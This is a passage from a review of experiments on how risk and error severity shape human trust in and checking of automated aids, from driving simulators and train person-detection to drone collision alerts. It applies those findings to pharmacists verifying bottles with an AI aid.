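The threat's effect on trust depended on how difficult the tracking was. Participants rated how much they trusted the aid based on its performance. When the circle needed more correction, the threatened group rated the aid higher than with easier tracking (48.5 against 45.2), while the other group rated it lower (42.8 against 46.3). Sato and colleagues conclude that risk raises trust when a task demands more attention.

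The evidence for this is moderate at best. The Bayes factor is 4.6, meaning the data are 4.6 times as likely if the effect of the threat depends on the tracking task as if it doesn't. When the two tracking conditions are combined, the data are slightly more likely if the threat has no effect on trust than if it has one. Participants also rated the two conditions as about equally demanding, so the pattern is hard to attribute to a heavier workload.

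In a pharmacy, how much people check matters more than how much trust they report, and the threat made no clear difference to checking in this experiment. The threatened group spent about the same share of its time looking at the gauges, and its speed and accuracy were also similar. However, most of the Bayes factors for these comparisons are close to 1, so they are weak evidence either way, and a larger experiment might well find an effect.

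Expected cost suggests one reason such a threat might not change how people treat a warning. The threat covered poor performance in general, so it presumably raised the costs of both ignoring a true warning and acting on a false one. If both costs rise tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the best threshold for acting.

Extra checking is more worthwhile when errors have worse consequences, as with the confirmation prompts in home medication systems. An experimenter who makes the consequences of every error worse together should therefore look for more checking, but has little reason to expect people to shift toward making one type of error over the other.

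### Points, bonuses and simulated roads

Scoring with points lets an experimenter set a penalty for each error. Zhao and colleagues planned such an experiment on driving, with 80 people, and described it in a paper before they had any results. A simulated car would steer, hold its speed and avoid collisions by itself while the driver searched for the letter Q among many Os. Each Q found would earn one point, and each activation of the emergency brake would lose five. The final score would determine a cash bonus of $0, $5, $15 or $35 on top of a $15 base payment.

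Zhao and colleagues planned to divide drivers into four groups. One group's car would give false alarms about stopped vehicles, another's would fail to warn of real ones, a third's would do both, and the last group's would make no errors. Every driver would take both a straight road (low risk) and a curvy one (high risk). The researchers would measure trust by questionnaire and by how much time drivers spent looking at the road.

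These points would reward a driver for looking away longer if doing so found six more Qs, even if it also caused one more emergency stop. The dollar value of a stop is also unclear, because losing five points might cost a driver nothing or might drop them from the top bonus to the next one down and cost $20. A curve may make trouble more likely, but the penalty for an emergency stop is the same on both roads.

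Zhao and colleagues predicted that misses would damage trust more than false alarms, because a miss can lead to a crash. They also predicted that both errors would damage trust more on the straight road, where drivers expect the automation to cope. Similarly, a pharmacist might lose more trust in an aid that misreads a large, clearly marked tablet than in one that misreads a tiny, worn tablet, regardless of which drug is more dangerous. Trust would then depend on both how surprising an error is and how much harm it could do.

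Zhao and colleagues review mixed results from earlier studies. Chancey and colleagues tried to use risk to explain why misses and false alarms affect trust differently, but found nothing significant. Petersen and colleagues found that risk from automation errors did affect trust, although they tested only false alarms.

Several of the same researchers later reported another driving experiment, with 37 participants, in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). They varied the reliability of the automated driving, which they call internal risk, and the visibility, which they call external risk. According to the published highlights, trust fell when the system was less reliable but not when visibility was low.

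In Sheridan's terms, lower reliability raises the probability that the automation makes an error. Poor visibility can make a drive more dangerous without making the automation any worse. Drivers who trusted the system equally in good and poor visibility may have been judging only its ability, which would be reasonable.

Satterfield's dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, compared trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk and tested whether experience with the automation changed the effect. Trust fell when people had seen the automation fail during training, but findings on whether higher risk also reduced trust were mixed. The abstract doesn't include the number of participants or what was at risk, such as points or money, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

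### Errors that would have hurt someone

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments, each with 33 people. Participants looked at sequences of ten pictures of people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people an AI had supposedly found, although no real AI was involved. After each sequence, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had performed. An instruction video had told them that the AI's only job was to find people and that it could not judge danger.

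Participants took danger into account anyway. In the second experiment, the average rating was 95.1 when the AI found everyone and raised no false alarms, 78.8 when it raised false alarms, and 65.3 when it missed people. The table divides the ratings by where the missed person or wrongly marked object was. "On the tracks" means anywhere a passing train would have hit the person or object.

| Position | Rating after a miss | Rating after a false alarm |
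|---|---|---|
| On the tracks, under 40 meters away | 38.3 | Too few cases |
| On the tracks, 40 to 80 meters | 53.4 | Too few cases |
| On the tracks, over 80 meters | 56.6 | Too few cases |
| Off the tracks, under 40 meters | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Off the tracks, 40 to 80 meters | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Off the tracks, over 80 meters | 80.1 | 81.8 |

When the missed person was off the tracks and at least 40 meters away, participants rated a miss about as mildly as a false alarm. They rated a miss 42 points lower when the person was on the tracks just ahead of the train. Some of that gap could reflect skill, because a nearby person is easier to spot. But among people less than 40 meters away, being on the tracks still made a 30-point difference, although the pictures may have differed in other ways.

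The rating also varied with the number of people in the scene. It averaged 50.9 when the AI missed the only person there, 77.9 when it missed someone in a scene with five to seven people, and 57.8 when there were eight or more.

The ratings show the order of people's concerns more reliably than their size. Compared with a perfect performance, the AI's rating fell 57 points when it missed the person just ahead of the train and 15 points when it missed the distant bystander. The first drop is less than four times the second, but few people would say that running someone over is only four times as bad as overlooking a person who was never in danger. The ratings can't reflect the real ratio because the scale stops at zero.

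Freel and colleagues varied how severe an error was and when it occurred. They asked 364 people online to imagine that they were military operators looking for security risks, or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, and for the rest it made no mistakes. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which false alarms were severe. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

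Severity on its own had only a small effect on trust, which averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the minor ones. Freel and colleagues give the effect size as 0.04, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.01. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

They also conclude that people forgave late, severe mistakes more readily on social media than in the military setting, but the evidence for this is weak. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting, which was statistically significant, and by 0.55 on social media, which was not. With an average of 23 people in each condition, the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. The overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting.

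Some of the participants' comments suggest that false alarms shouldn't be assumed to be minor errors. One person wrote that the mistake "could have ended lives". A false alarm in a pharmacy usually leads to a second look at a bottle, but in other work it could lead to an attack on someone harmless.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared a medical setting with an academic one. In the medical experiment, 166 people watched a video and imagined being the patient while a technician scanned a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two errors or none. When there were errors, a reference book or an AI helped the technician correct them, so every scan ended well. The researchers then combined the participants' ratings with earlier data from 157 people who had judged an academic advisor in a similar arrangement.

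The expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert, and there was no evidence that they lowered them more in medicine than in advising. In medicine, participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI (5.7 against 4.6), but automatic monitoring made no clear difference in advising.

Stakes may still matter despite this result. The AI was always right, so the experiment could not show how people react to a faulty aid. The only harm from errors was that the technician had to repeat part of the scan. The advising participants had used an interactive program, while the medical participants watched a short video, and that difference could have hidden an effect of the stakes.

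### Why the results disagree

These experiments changed different parts of the expected-cost calculation. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues changed how often the automation went wrong. Sato and colleagues threatened participants with a penalty for doing badly, whatever the error. In the studies by Müller and by Freel and colleagues, participants had nothing of their own at stake, but errors differed in how much harm they would have done to other people.

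There is no reason to expect people to respond to all of these in the same way. Someone who sees an AI overlook a person on the tracks has learned something about that AI, but someone who hears that a mistake will mean more time in the laboratory has no reason to change their opinion of the aid.

Other experiments vary the type of error but not the stakes. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to equally noticeable false alarms. According to the abstract, trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of unreliable aid, but people acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses and relied on the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms.

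People sensibly depended on each aid where it was more likely to be right. A researcher who only asked about trust would have seen no difference between the two aids. But the result can't show how people would respond if a collision had worse consequences.

Some of the confusion arises because "trust" can mean either believing that an aid is accurate or being willing to depend on it. A pharmacist could believe that an aid is right 98 percent of the time for every drug and still refuse to depend on it when the bottle is for a heart patient. Researchers would then see the effect of the stakes in how often the pharmacist double-checked, but not in answers to a questionnaire about the aid's ability.

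Some physical signs of perceived risk are more useful than others. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022) reports that braking was an effective sign of high perceived risk and low trust, and that pupil size was related to perceived risk in the most critical events. Heart rates rose in response to events on the road, but not in proportion to how critical the events were. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025) uses eye tracking to study the consequences of error directly, with 35 participants in an AI-assisted task, but the summary in its listing gives no findings.

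There is fairly good evidence that people judge an AI more harshly for errors that could do more harm. It is still unclear whether people check more when they have something at stake themselves. Sato and colleagues found no clear change in where people looked, but the wider research reviewed by Stuck and colleagues links risk to behavior.

### Standing in for an injured patient

Researchers can't expose patients to harm to study how pharmacists respond, but they can at least reproduce a cost ratio with payments. Suppose the pharmacists in the checkbox experiment had lost $8.40 from their $150 payment for each miss and 10 cents for each false alarm, a ratio of 84. With the errors they actually made, the average pharmacist would have lost about $19 with the plain aid and $11 with the histogram. Researchers could afford penalties like these and use them to test whether people reject more bottles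 when a miss costs them more.

However, they would not reproduce the decision a pharmacist faces at work. If 0.25 percent of bottles are wrong and a miss costs 84 times as much as a false alarm, a pharmacist should reject a bottle only if its appearance is at least 4.75 times as likely for a wrong fill as for a right one. In the experiment, 24 percent of bottles were wrong, so the same cost ratio would lower that threshold to about 0.04. Under the bell-curve model, a pharmacist with the plain aid would then earn the most by rejecting about a third of the correctly filled bottles.

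To bring the threshold back to 4.75, the experimenters would have to penalize a miss only two-thirds as much as a false alarm, which would treat dispensing the wrong drug as the lesser mistake. When wrong bottles are this common, an experiment can't have both a realistic ratio of penalties and a realistic threshold.

With payments, the loss also falls on the participant rather than on a patient. A participant who misses a bottle loses $8.40, whereas a pharmacist who misses one may hurt a patient and then face guilt, a complaint or a lawsuit. Some people will take far more care over a stranger's health than over a bonus, while others may stop thinking about the patient after thousands of bottles without incident. Experiments with payments of a few dollars can't show which response is more common.

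The timing of consequences also differs between the experiment and a working pharmacy. In the experiment, the pharmacists learned after each aided decision whether they had been right, so a penalty could have followed at once. In a pharmacy, the middle estimates imply that one patient is harmed for every 125,000 bottles. At 1,215 prescriptions a week, that is about one patient every two years, and the pharmacist may never hear about it. People in a laboratory could learn from their losses within an hour, so a paid experiment is a poor guide to habits that form over years.

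Descriptions and pictures of imagined harm can show which errors people consider worse, since Müller's participants cared about a stranger on the tracks without any payment. A pharmacy could use the same method to ask its staff which mix-ups worry them most before it sets an error cost for each group of drugs.

But rating a visible error is much easier than finding a hidden one. Müller's participants could compare the original picture with the marked one and see whom the AI had left out. A pharmacist checking a bottle doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Knowing how dangerous it would be to miss a heart drug might make the pharmacist look longer, but it doesn't make two similar white tablets easier to tell apart.

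Researchers can also study people in settings where errors have real consequences. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) did this with drivers in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*. A pharmacy already stocks drugs that differ widely in how much harm an error could cause, so it could record how long pharmacists spend on high-risk and low-risk bottles before and after an aid is introduced. Dangerous drugs may have stricter procedures or more distinctive pills, which would make a single comparison misleading, but the change over time would still be informative. If pharmacists took longer over dangerous drugs before the aid was introduced but not afterward, the pharmacy would have reason to test whether they were missing more of the aid's errors on those drugs.
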